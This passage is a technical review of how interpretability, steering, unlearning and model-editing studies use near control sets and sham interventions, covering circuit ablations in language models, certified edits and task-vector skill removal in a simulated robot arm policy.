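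That measure has its own weakness, because a phone number can become less probable and still be the model's first choice. Lee and colleagues therefore also required the detail to fall in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and required both effects to be at least five times those of a random direction of the same size at every token. Of the 36 cases, only the one for names at layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B passed.

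Random directions were sometimes too weak a control. For names at layer 8 of the same model, the selected feature had a larger effect than random directions, but 14 of 20 directions taken from other features in the same autoencoder had a larger effect than the selected feature. In the case that passed, none of 20 such directions came close to the selected feature's effect. Here, results on the control sets agreed with those from the sham interventions. The successful intervention changed accuracy on two medical tests and MMLU by at most one point, while two of the failed ones lowered it by 12 to 34 points.

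### Steering against medical hallucinations

A sham can also change how a statistically significant effect is interpreted. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's activations when its answer to a medical question was false. The classifiers worked fairly well on all four models tested. Steering the neurons most closely associated with false answers then changed the models' output by 0.012 on the paper's scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.007 to 0.019. Steering random neurons, as a sham, changed it by 0.008, and the interval for the difference between the two included zero. Without the sham, the targeted steering would have appeared to have a small but real effect.

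Random neurons are a questionable sham here because they also carry the signal. A classifier using 500 random neurons detected false answers almost as well as the best classifier. Targeted steering might therefore do no better than steering random neurons because the relevant information is widespread, not because steering it is useless. But Vankadaru and colleagues also included unrelated directions among their controls, and found no significant advantage for targeted steering in any of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Stronger steering didn't reliably improve accuracy either.

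Some of the 16 tests had little chance of detecting an advantage. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave only 89 false answers, and the steering test used a fifth of the data, so there were about 18 errors to correct. The evidence against targeted steering comes mainly from the datasets where the models made hundreds of errors.

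## Removing a task's circuit: damage to other tasks

A sham intervention can remove components selected in the same way for a different task, rather than random heads. If removing the components selected for science questions impairs addition as much as removing those selected for addition, the addition components aren't specific to addition.

A circuit is a small group of components, with the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour. To test whether a proposed circuit is necessary, researchers usually remove it and check that the behaviour gets worse. To test whether it is sufficient, they disable everything else and check that the behaviour remains. Neither test involves a second task. A component that helps the model recognise words at all would therefore pass the necessity test for every task, and would probably be part of any sufficient circuit, even though it reveals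 nothing about how the model does a particular task such as addition.

### Six tasks and their circuits

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used other tasks' circuits as shams. Their six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, working out which of two people received something, finding an object's colour in a passage, answering easy school science questions, and answering hard ones. They tested five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

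To find a circuit, they paired each question with an altered version that had a different answer, such as a different sum. The direct way to score a component (one attention head or one whole feed-forward block) is to replace its activation on one version with its activation on the other and measure how the probability of the right answer changes. That takes a separate run for every component, so they used two approximations, EAP-IG and RelP, which estimate all the effects together from gradients. For each of 1,000 questions per task, they kept the top-scoring 10% of components. A task's circuit consists of the components kept for at least half of its questions.

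They then set the circuit's outputs to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new questions. As a random control, they drew components from outside the circuit, aiming to match its number of heads and blocks. Their necessity score is the accuracy with the control removed minus the accuracy with the circuit removed, divided by the original accuracy.

The comparison with other tasks uses the specificity gap. If Δ(*A*, *B*) is the drop in accuracy on task *A* after removing task *B*'s circuit, the gap for *A* is

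Δ(*A*, *A*) − the average of Δ(*A*, *B*) over the other five tasks *B*.

Li and Subramani found a large gap for addition in Gemma 2 2B when they built circuits from individual neurons instead of heads and blocks. Removing addition's own circuit eliminated all of the model's accuracy at addition. Removing another task's circuit reduced that accuracy by somewhat under a third on average, so the gap was about 70% of the original accuracy.

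The table gives averages over models and tasks, except for consistency, which is a median. Consistency is the share of a single question's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The last row gives the results of replacing each output with its average value instead of zero.

| | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
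| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, zeroing | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, averages | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

With EAP-IG, removing a task's own heads and blocks hurt that task only 0.7 points more than removing another task's. Many circuits were nearly the same. In Gemma, the circuits for true-or-false expressions and for working out who received something were identical, so swapping one for the other changes nothing. RelP's larger gap of 5.4 points came almost entirely from the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. It ranged from −1.0 to 1.1 in the other three models.

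### How much of the model the ablation removed

I think these small gaps are weaker evidence than they look, because the ablations were drastic. A model has few feed-forward blocks, and each is far larger than an attention head. Gemma 2 2B has 26, and its EAP-IG circuit for addition contained about 24 of them. Llama-3.2-3B's addition circuit contained all 28. A model with that many blocks ablated can hardly do anything. Its accuracy ends up near the floor whichever task's circuit was removed, which forces the gap towards zero.

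The random control has a related problem. The reported sizes imply that every EAP-IG circuit of heads and blocks contained more than half of its model's feed-forward blocks, which left too few outside the circuit to build a random control with the same composition. The necessity score of 0.56 must therefore partly reflect the difference between losing feed-forward blocks and losing attention heads.

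RelP's results fit this explanation. The gap appeared in Gemma, where RelP's circuits contained at most half of the blocks. In the other models, most circuits contained more than half. When Li and Subramani kept only the top 1% of components, the circuit for addition was specific in most models.

A further experiment suggests that the lack of specificity isn't only a floor effect. Li and Subramani kept only the components that appeared in the circuit of every question, which made the EAP-IG circuits about a third as large. They then split each pair of task circuits into shared and exclusive parts. For five of the six tasks, removing the exclusive part of the task's circuit hurt the other tasks at least about as much as the task itself. Addition was again the exception. Removing its exclusive part reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

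### What the tasks share

In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, made up of 14 feed-forward blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads directed most of its attention to the marker that begins every text. The other two attended to the words that mattered for each task. Li and Subramani didn't analyse the 14 blocks, but suggest that they do general work such as storing facts and converting words into a usable form.

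Addition and science questions share most of their components but have no obvious algorithm in common. Earlier researchers often took such overlap as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani cite a case in GPT-2 Medium where two tasks shared 78% of their attention heads.

A model that reuses the same components to look things up can apply them to new material, which may be part of why models generalise. Sharing components between tasks is therefore not necessarily a fault in the model or the method, and may reflect how the model really works. But the shared components are a poor place to intervene when the aim is to remove one task and keep the rest.

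### Neurons are more specific but less consistent

Circuits of single neurons give much larger gaps than circuits of whole blocks, partly because they remove less of the model. The average neuron circuit in Gemma 2 2B contained 2,242 of the model's 239,616 feed-forward neurons, less than 1%. The gap shrank as the circuits grew, to 18.1 points for EAP-IG and 14.8 for RelP with the top 30% of neurons for each question instead of the top 10%. A fair comparison between neurons and whole blocks would use ablations that do equal damage to unrelated text.

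The drawback of using neurons is that the circuits vary widely from question to question. Only about 4% of the neurons in a typical question's circuit belonged to the task's circuit, so a fixed list of neurons describes very little of what the model does on any one question. On the task of identifying who received something, removing the neurons shared across questions did not change accuracy.

An experiment with sparse autoencoder features on the same task suggests why. Removing the 256 features shared by at least half of the questions left Gemma 2 2B's accuracy at 100%, but removing each question's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the right name differ from question to question. Features were otherwise about as specific as neurons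 and only slightly more consistent.

### Which circuit is the right one?

Zeroing outputs can cause extra harm by pushing activations outside their normal range, but replacing outputs with their averages gave similar gaps (last row of the table). Averages don't entirely remove the concern, because each is a plausible value for one block, but a model never normally has two dozen blocks at their averages at once.

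A bigger problem is that changing the discovery method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. EAP-IG's and RelP's circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

Both methods could be partly right, because a model may have several sets of components that can each do the same job. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, looked for small sets of units that could produce a single next word in a model the size of GPT-2. The search kept a set of units at one position, zeroed all the others there, and checked that the model still chose the same word. The median set had eight of the model's 46,080 units, and eight random units never worked in 115 attempts. Searches from two different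 starting points often found different sets, with an average overlap of 0.31 and no shared units in a fifth of the pairs.

Spare capacity can also make a component that contributes a lot in an intact model look unimportant when someone removes it. When Oskin removed the units that contributed most to a word's score, the score fell by only 42 to 50% of what they had contributed, because the remaining units partly made up for the loss.

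### Circuit overlap and spillover from edits

If two skills share components, changing one should disturb the other, just as ROME's edits spill over to subjects with similar keys. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reforming the Mechanism*, tested this for patterns of logical reasoning in Qwen2.5-3B. One pattern might be "if A or B then C; C is false; is B true?", with versions about mountains, medicine and other subjects. They found each pattern's circuit by scoring the connections between components and keeping the top 5%, then measured the distance between two circuits. One of their three measures is

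*d* = 1 − Σ min(*w*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ) / Σ max(*w*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ),

where *w*ᵢ and *w*ⱼ are a connection's importance scores for patterns *i* and *j*, and the sums run over the connections in either circuit. The distance is 0 for identical circuits and 1 for circuits with nothing in common. They then trained the model on examples of pattern *i* and recorded the interference, which is how far accuracy on pattern *j* moved in either direction.

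Interference was larger when the circuits were closer, with all three measures and across random seeds. Lei and colleagues call this the Circuit-Interference Law and describe interference as proportional to overlap, but a correlation doesn't establish a law or a cause. Patterns with similar circuits may also have similar wording, which could cause interference by itself. The interference measure also counts improvements, so it doesn't separate harm from useful transfer. The distance from *i* to *j* equals the distance from *j* to *i*, so distance can't predict the asymmetric side effects seen in steering experiments.

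Changing the overlap between circuits is a better test than observing it. Lei and colleagues' method, REdit, first trains the model to make circuits for different patterns less alike and circuits for the same pattern more alike. They then apply an ordinary fine-tuning edit. Locality is the share of correct answers on other patterns that stay correct after the edit, and generality is accuracy on other examples of the edited pattern.

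| Difficulty | Locality, plain edit | Locality, REdit | Generality, plain edit | Generality, REdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 84.9% | 94.3% | 63.8% | 74.1% |
| Level 2 | 91.5% | 94.3% | 58.4% | 64.8% |
| Level 3 | 92.3% | 94.4% | 50.1% | 55.0% |

A weaker edit can't explain the higher locality, because generality rose too. However, REdit also includes two safeguards that protect the model's existing answers while its circuits change. Removing either one lowered level 1 locality to about 90%, still above the plain edit's 84.9%. Lei and colleagues didn't run the natural sham control, which would apply the safeguards without separating the circuits, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reducing overlap.

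### Editing a single unit

Another approach is to train a network from the start so that its units share less. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) describes a 125-million-parameter model whose feed-forward units are simple logical operations. Each unit receives two signals, *A* and *B*, between 0 and 1, and computes either *A* × *B* ("A and B") or *A* × (1 − *B*) ("A and not B"). Training pushes the signals towards 0 or 1, so that each unit is clearly on or off.

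Oskin edited a unit by making it promote a chosen word whenever it was active. The control set was every position in the text where the unit was inactive, and collateral damage was the KL divergence between the original and edited predictions at those positions. When the edits were equally effective, those in the seventh to ninth of the model's 12 layers caused 184 times less collateral damage than edits to a conventional model. Edits in the last three layers caused 52 times less, and edits in the first three caused only 1.4 times less.

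Most of this advantage probably comes from the choice of control set. If a unit's activity at some position is *a*, the edit adds *a* × *βe* to the activations there, where *e* is the promoted word's vector and *β* is the strength. When *a* is zero, the edit adds nothing. The control therefore mainly tests whether a unit's activity is exactly zero when it counts as inactive, which is rarely true of conventional units. Over all positions, the divergence was 0.019 for the logical model and 0.026 for the conventional one, a ratio of only 1.4. These figures include the intended changes, so they aren't a clean control either.

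A more useful control set would contain positions where the unit is active but the new word is unwanted. For example, if someone edits a unit to promote "Paris" after mentions of France, and the unit is also active after mentions of Germany, the measure would count "Paris" after "Germany" as part of the edit's success.

Oskin's conjunction experiment has a design closer to this. It gave one unit a detector for "king" and another for "France", then tested texts containing both words, either one alone, or neither. The unit's activity reached 0.35 with both words and was zero in the other three cases. These are good near controls for when the unit turns on, but they don't show how editing its output would affect the model's predictions.

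Oskin also tested sharing directly by training a second version of the same model with a penalty on units that tend to be active together. The average number of later units that read a given concept fell from 21 to 1.4, with no loss on the usual quality tests. In the original version, moving a concept required editing a median of 562 units, and collateral damage rose from 0.002 to 0.014 as the edit grew stronger. In the second version, the edit required changing only one unit, and the damage stayed near 0.0001. These results fit the idea that sharing causes collateral damage, but each comes from one training run of a small model. Oskin also warns that a network that reuses so little might be worse at combining familiar ideas in new ways, which the quality tests didn't cover.

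Narrow edits can also work in conventional models if they use a spare unit. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin wrote a new association into an unused unit, which moved the target word from 578th place to first and raised the loss on held-out text by 0.25%. A ROME-style update raised the loss about 40 times as much just to get the word into the top ten. However, held-out text is a far control set, so this comparison doesn't show what happened to closely related associations.

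### Proofs of zero collateral damage

For very small networks, a proof can replace the control set. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, consider a network with one hidden layer and two outputs, one for a skill to remove and one for a skill to keep. The output for the skill to keep is

*b* + Σ *w*ⱼ*r*ⱼ,

where *b* is a constant, *r*ⱼ is the activity of hidden neuron *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight from that neuron to this output. Removing neuron *j* changes the output by −*w*ⱼ*r*ⱼ. If *w*ⱼ is zero for every neuron in the edit, the output stays the same on every possible input, and no control set could reveal any damage because there is none.

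The proof requires that the two skills share no neurons at the output, but Li and Subramani found that heads and blocks lack this separation. The proof also doesn't extend to deeper networks, where later layers can mix the effects of an edit into other outputs. For these networks, Uddin and colleagues used a solver to check each edited network separately. They report a certified radius, which is how far inputs can move beyond a specified region with the skill still proven to work.

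In a tiny transformer, the edit provably removed one skill and preserved the other, but the preserved skill's radius, or safety margin, fell by more than 60%, from 0.034 to 0.013. An accuracy test inside the original region would have shown no damage. Similarly, in the refusal experiments, models that still refused plain harmful requests had become easier to jailbreak.

Uddin and colleagues also prove that no fixed, finite set of tests on a network's outputs can guarantee that a skill is gone. They constructed an edited network that passed 40,401 evenly spaced tests but kept the skill in a band of inputs 0.0006 wide, between the test points. The same construction could presumably hide a small region of damage from a control set. Small regions that the tests missed also arose without deliberate construction in three of 160 trained networks with four or five inputs. Each covered less than two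 millionths of the possible inputs, so they matter mainly if someone is searching for them.

Certified edits are far from practical use. On a standard two-layer transformer, Uddin and colleagues' search found no separable circuit of heads and feed-forward parts, so they blocked attention to particular positions. Their certificate covers small changes to the numbers that represent each token. Swapping a single token moves those numbers about 324 times as far as the largest change covered. A proof also needs an exact rule for when a skill is present. Such a rule exists for adding two numbers, but nobody has one for knowledge of hazardous biology.

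## Removing a skill from a robot policy: testing every remaining skill

Testing whether a robot has a skill is easier than testing whether a language model knows hazardous biology, because researchers can check, for example, whether a drawer is open at the end of an attempt. A robot trained on ten tasks also has few enough skills that researchers can remove one and test all the others. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, subtracting task vectors to remove skills from a simulated robot arm's policy. The policy is the network that controls the arm, and it takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

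### Subtracting a task vector

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, defined a task vector as the change in a model's weights caused by training it on one task:

*τ* = *θ*(after training) − *θ*(before training).

Adding *τ* to the original weights gives the trained model. Subtracting it should make a model worse at the task:

*θ*(edited) = *θ* − *ατ*,

where *α* is the strength. If training raised one weight by 0.04, for instance, subtraction at a strength of 0.5 lowers that weight by 0.02.

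Ilharco and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. In the largest classifier, subtraction cut average accuracy on eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on the control, a general photograph collection called ImageNet, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size in every layer lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but left average target accuracy at 60.9%. However, they chose the highest subtraction strength that preserved at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. This rule guaranteed a small loss on the control, so the informative result is how far target accuracy fell within that limit.

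### Why the robot has to run whole tasks

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer per picture, a robot makes a long series of movements, and each one changes what its cameras show next. A small error can put the arm in an unfamiliar position, where its next movement is likely to be worse. Comparing a policy's predictions with a recorded human demonstration doesn't reveal how errors build up, because the recording continues correctly whatever the policy predicts.

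In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) compared this kind of prediction error with the results of 930 attempts by a real arm. The policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, usually because the arm never left its resting position. Demonstrations can't reveal that failure, since the demonstrator always moved. The error measure covered fewer steps for this policy than for the others, which made it look better by comparison. But two policies measured over the same number of steps succeeded 38% and 73% of the time despite having nearly equal errors.

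Prediction error can also be a misleading measure of an edit's effects. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, subtracting a task vector raised the error on recorded demonstrations more than adding two vectors did. Yet a control skill still had a 90% success rate after the subtraction, while the addition reduced it to zero.

Even when a test runs whole tasks, reporting only an average can hide the loss of a single skill. In *VLA-Forget*, Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) removed behaviours from robot policies by further training, and reported pooled scores for the retained data and one overall success rate.

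### Ten removals and three outcomes

Wang and colleagues started with a policy that had learned the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal, a simulated benchmark. For each task, they trained an expert from a shared starting model and subtracted that expert's task vector from the ten-task policy at a strength of 1. They then ran each edited policy 20 times on each of the ten tasks.

A control skill's retention is its success rate after the edit divided by its rate before. The table gives the mean and the lowest retention over the nine controls, in per cent.

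| Skill removed | Target success, before and after | Mean retention | Lowest retention | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 95 → 0 | 44 | 0 | Separation |
| Wine bottle on the cabinet | 100 → 0 | 64 | 0 | Separation |
| Open the top drawer, put the bowl inside | 95 → 5 | 51 | 0 | Separation |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 100 → 0 | 65 | 5 | Separation |
| Cream cheese in the bowl | 100 → 15 | 64 | 5 | Separation |
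| Bowl on the stove | 100 → 100 | 44 | 5 | Resistant |
| Bowl on the cabinet | 100 → 30 | 10 | 0 | Resistant |
| Turn on the stove | 100 → 100 | 37 | 0 | Resistant |
| Bowl on the plate | 100 → 0 | 0 | 0 | Collapse |
| Wine bottle on the rack | 95 → 0 | 0 | 0 | Collapse |

"Separation" means that the target skill's success rate fell to 20% or less while the control skills still averaged at least 40%. This standard is lenient because a robot can meet it after losing more than half of its other abilities.

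The strangest results come from the skills that resisted removal. Subtracting the vector for putting the bowl on the stove left that skill perfect but destroyed more than half of the rest. Wang and colleagues say the controls stay high in these cases because the edit never suppresses its target, but their retention figures of 44%, 10% and 37% contradict this.

Removing the same skill can have a different outcome in a different policy. Wang and colleagues repeated four of the removals on π0.5, a larger policy that generates movements differently, and all four changed category. Both stove skills that had resisted removal fell to zero while the controls kept more than half their performance. The same happened with putting the bowl on the plate, whose removal had previously caused a collapse. Removing the wine-bottle-on-cabinet skill now left the controls at only 30%. The comparison is rough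 because each removal had only three controls and the experts' training differed.

### A random direction of the same size

As a sham intervention, Wang and colleagues moved the weights the same distance in a random direction and tested four skills. Success at opening the middle drawer fell from 100% to 75%, compared with zero after subtracting that skill's own vector. Adding the vector instead left success at 50%. The effect on the target skill therefore depends heavily on the direction of the change.

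It is less clear how much the direction of the change matters for the controls. In this four-skill experiment, subtracting any of the other three skills' vectors reduced success at the top-drawer task to zero. The same random change cut success at that task from 95% to 40%, so the skill is evidently fragile, and part of the loss from subtracting those vectors probably reflects the size of the disturbance. Wang and colleagues report only one random direction, so it is uncertain how much of the loss this explains.

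### New starting positions after tuning the strength

Picking the best of several strengths tends to overstate its precision, just as picking the most influential attention heads tends to overstate their effects. Wang and colleagues therefore used one set of starting positions to choose a strength for each of the five separated skills, aiming for the smallest at which the target skill failed every time. They then retested these strengths on 20 new starting positions.

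| Skill removed | Chosen strength | Target successes, new starts | Mean retention at strength 1, old starts | Mean retention at chosen strength, new starts | Worst control's success, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer | 0.75 | 0 of 20 | 44% | 78% | 35% |
| Wine bottle on cabinet | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 64% | 65% | 0% |
| Top drawer and bowl | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 51% | 48% | 0% |
| Plate | 1.0 | 0 of 20 | 65% | 65% | 0% |
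| Cream cheese | 1.25 | 0 of 20 | 64% | 4% | 0% |

Mean retention over the five skills fell from 58% in the first test to 52% in the second. The drop came from the cream cheese edit rather than the new starting positions, since retention hardly changed for edits whose strength stayed the same. At a strength of 1, the policy still succeeded at the cream cheese task in 3 of 20 attempts. A stronger edit eliminated those three successes but also removed nearly all of the policy's other skills. Wang and colleagues had chosen the higher strength from the target task's results alone, so they had no control that could have revealed this damage.

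The middle-drawer edit gives a more direct test of whether tuning inflated the results. Wang and colleagues had compared edit strengths on three of its control skills, which succeeded 75% of the time from the old starting positions and 65% from the new ones. The unedited policy also dropped on these skills, from 98% to 90%, so harder starting positions account for most of the difference. The six controls not used in that comparison did better, at 78%. Tuning seems to have inflated the results little here, though searching more settings might inflate them more.

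New starting positions are also a mild test, since LIBERO has a fixed set of only 50 per task (*Beyond Reconstruction*, 2026). *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another policy succeeded 96.75% of the time on the standard benchmark but only 60.77% when the robot's own starting position varied. An edited policy might do even worse under such changes.

### The mean and the worst control

The edits for the wine bottle and the plate each kept 65% of control performance on average, and each eliminated at least one other skill. An average of 65% could mean that every skill became somewhat less reliable, or that the robot lost about three of its nine remaining skills and kept the rest. Users therefore need the result for each skill to know whether the ones they depend on still work.

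The worst of nine scores tends to be low partly by chance, so it should be compared with the worst score of an unedited policy. Wang and colleagues' comparison of ways to remove the middle-drawer skill allows this. All five methods reduced the target skill's score to 0 of 20. Two of them, NegGrad+ and gradient difference, combine gradient ascent with training on the retained skills.

| Policy | Mean control success | Worst control | Top-drawer task |
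|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93.3% | 85% | 85% |
| Task-vector subtraction | 73.9% | 35% | 35% |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NegGrad+ | 66.1% | 0% | 65% |
| Gradient difference | 88.3% | 35% | 35% |
| Retrained without the skill | 95.6% | 85% | 90% |

Gradient difference has a much better mean result than subtraction across the control tasks, but its worst result is just as bad. Both methods badly damaged the top-drawer task. This damage was an avoidable side effect of removing the middle-drawer skill, since the retrained policy never opened the middle drawer but still completed the top-drawer task in 18 of 20 attempts.

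The subtracted policy had not entirely lost the target skill, either. After 250 steps of further training on the middle-drawer task, it succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts, while a model that had never learned the task still failed all 20.

### What 20 attempts can show

With no successes in 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 0 to 16%. With 7 successes it is about 18% to 57%, and with 17 it is about 64% to 95%. Twenty attempts are therefore enough to show that the top-drawer task got much worse, but not to detect a control skill dropping from 90% to 75%. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one would take several hundred attempts per policy.

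Results also vary between repeated runs. Wang and colleagues tested one edited policy twice from the same starting positions. It performed the supposedly removed skill in four of 20 attempts the first time and one of 20 the second. Small numerical differences in the simulator and the network can change how an attempt ends.

More attempts would not remove the variation between training runs, which was larger. Wang and colleagues trained the middle-drawer expert three times with the same settings. Subtracting the resulting vectors at a strength of 1 left the success rate on the target skill at 0%, 70% and 5%. With the second expert, this skill would have counted as resistant. The table of ten removals comes from a single training run, so the split into five, three and two could easily change.

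Averaging over many attempts can also create false confidence. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a robustness benchmark, pooled 168,000 attempts and found that the confidence interval became about twelve times wider after accounting for correlation between attempts at the same task. Similarly, the mean over the controls comes from 180 attempts but only nine skills, which limits how well it can predict the result for a tenth skill.

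### Removing several skills

Single subtractions could not be combined without damaging the remaining skills. When Wang and colleagues subtracted the middle-drawer and wine-bottle-on-cabinet vectors together, the success rate on both targets fell to zero, but the remaining skills succeeded only 10% of the time. With three or more vectors, the success rate fell to zero on every skill they tested. They had reduced the strength each time to keep the total change in the weights about as large as in a single subtraction, so a larger change doesn't explain the collapse.

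They also tried removing any overlap between the two vectors. At full strength, the policy still collapsed. At half strength, the control they tested still succeeded 100% of the time, but the targets also succeeded 15 to 40% of the time. An edit that passes its controls when applied alone therefore needs to be tested again with any other edits that will be applied with it.

### Similar weights and similar tasks

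A quicker check would be to see whether two skills' task vectors point in similar directions. In LIBERO-Goal, removing one skill damaged others even though their task vectors hardly overlap, with an average cosine similarity of 0.011. Across 56 pairs of removed and control skills, similarity had almost no relation to the damage (rank correlation −0.03). All the similarities lay between 0.003 and 0.018, so the experiment didn't test whether a large overlap would matter.

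Results on three other sets of LIBERO tasks support this. Wang and colleagues removed four skills per set. The average similarity was about 0.014 in each set, but the damage varied greatly.

| Task set | Targets at 20% or less | Mean control success | Removals with separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 7 of 10 | 37.7% | 5 |
| Spatial | 1 of 4 | 61.7% | 0 |
| Object | 3 of 4 | 5.8% | 0 |
| Long | 2 of 4 | 11.7% | 0 |

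Spatial has the highest control score but no successful removals. Two of its four subtractions had almost no effect, leaving the target and every control at 90% or more. Without those two, mean control success is about 24%. Averaging control scores over edits that have almost no effect can make an ineffective method look precise.

Wang and colleagues suspect that removing one skill damages others when the tasks share behaviour. Every Object task involves picking something up and putting it in a basket, and the Long tasks reuse the same intermediate steps. This is plausible, but they neither measured nor varied the overlap. They also ran all of the Object and Long removals at a strength of 1, although the middle-drawer edit in the Goal set had preserved far more of the other skills at 0.75. Some of these removals might have spared more skills at a lower strength.

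## How often published evaluations include these controls

Nobody seems to have counted how many papers on unlearning, editing, steering or ablation use a near control set or a sham intervention. Papers written to expose collateral damage include such controls by design, so they don't represent the more typical paper, which proposes a new method and reports whatever tests its authors chose. The evidence about those choices comes from surveys, researchers' remarks about their own fields, and individual papers. It shows that the use of controls differs between kinds of intervention, but it doesn't support a percentage for any of them.

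### Fact editing

Controls are most routine in fact editing. According to *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), editing papers typically measure whether the edit worked, whether it carries over to paraphrases, and whether it leaves unrelated facts unchanged (locality). *EvoEdit* also reports a specificity score on both CounterFact and zsRE.

A locality score doesn't always come from a near control set. CounterFact measures locality with questions close to the edit, while zsRE uses questions that are not close, and Lyu and colleagues' definition of locality ("unrelated/peripheral knowledge") covers both. Counting the papers that report locality would therefore mix near control sets with far ones.

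The specificity score can also be uninformative. In Lyu and colleagues' tests of repeated editing on Llama 3 8B, ROME's specificity was 49.4% on CounterFact and 0.7% on zsRE. CounterFact's usual score compares only two answers, so a ruined model would get about 50% by chance, and the 49.4% is not evidence that half of the neighbouring facts survived. ROME's efficacy on zsRE was only 2.0%, which suggests that the model had collapsed.

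### Unlearning

*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, divides evaluation into how well the model has forgotten and how well it still works on everything else. This division does not require a test on material close to the target, and many papers use MMLU for the second part. *LUME* (2025), an unlearning benchmark, measures overall utility on MMLU. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) uses MMLU and three other general benchmarks to test "broader, unrelated knowledge".

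Li and colleagues note, in the unlearning paper with the "always" example, that metrics often come with the benchmark. A paper's controls can therefore depend on which benchmark it uses. TOFU, which asks models to forget invented authors, includes questions about real authors and the world in general. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (2025) reports results on both sets of questions. MUSE, another benchmark, has no similar measure, so for MUSE the paper added MMLU.

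The paper's preferred method scored 0.26 on that MMLU test, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing, and the paper presents this as the best preservation of utility. The other three methods scored between 0 and 0.21, so the comparison shows that they were worse at producing a valid answer, but not that the preferred method preserved the model's knowledge.

Some newer papers do test a neighbouring domain. RippleBench and the other tests of harmless biology do this, but their main purpose is evaluation. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (Zhong, Liu and Zhu, 2026) proposes a method and includes such a test, and it describes performance on neighbouring domains as "underexplored". For one target, the Harry Potter books, a language model generated concepts close to the target but outside it, such as the related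 series *Fantastic Beasts*. The multiple-choice questions offered the right answer, plausible wrong ones and options for declining to answer.

The table shows some of their results. The forgetting score measures overlap with the answers the model should no longer give, so lower is better. The other two columns show accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Forgetting score | Neighbouring questions | MMLU |
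|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 32.1 | 57.3 | 60.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 36.9 | 55.9 | 36.5 |
| NGDiff | 13.6 | 37.7 | 60.8 |
| FLAT | 0.7 | 42.7 | 58.9 |
| Zhong and colleagues' method | 2.7 | 58.5 | 59.2 |

With NGDiff, MMLU accuracy didn't change, but accuracy on neighbouring questions fell by almost 20 points. A paper that used only MMLU would have reported no damage. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 24 points on MMLU and only about one point on the neighbouring questions, without making the model forget anything. An evaluation needs both kinds of control set to detect both failures.

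Some of the drop in score on neighbouring questions may come from unnecessary refusals rather than lost knowledge, since the model could decline to answer. Zhong and colleagues also trained their own method on questions from the neighbouring domain, which makes its good score there less surprising. But they adapted NGDiff to the same goals, so a lack of such training doesn't explain NGDiff's drop.

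### Steering

In 2024, researchers who had tested steering vectors in several studies complained that many steering papers either did not measure the loss of general performance or measured it in ways that underestimated it, but they did not say how many. Some papers that year did measure it. *How Far Can You Steer?* points out that the 2024 paper introducing contrastive activation addition, a widely used form of steering, tested general capabilities. In another 2024 paper, Stickland and colleagues found that steering could harm answers to difficult questions as much as halving the computation used to train the model.

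Since then, several benchmarks have made side effects part of the standard test. Yang and colleagues, who built SteerScope, compared these benchmarks and found that each covered only some of the relevant side effects. Their coverage table shows whether each benchmark measures something separately, considers it only indirectly, or leaves it out. The table below summarises the gaps they describe for four benchmarks.

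| Benchmark | What it covers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench | 500 concepts, with tests of instruction-following and fluency | No other side effects |
| SteeringSafety | Side effects across nine areas related to safety | Steers only a chosen set of safety behaviours |
| FaithSteer-BENCH | General capabilities and reliability under changed conditions | One strength per method; no side effects on language quality or safety |
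| CLaS-Bench | Control over the language of the answer, in 32 languages | Specialised in language control |

A paper that evaluates a new method on AxBench alone would thus have two side-effect measures and no test of knowledge, mathematics or safety. The comparison is limited evidence of common practice because it covers benchmarks, not the much larger number of papers that propose methods. Yang and colleagues also chose the categories themselves, so their own benchmark covers them best. Finally, the categories describe only what a benchmark measures, not whether anyone ran a sham.

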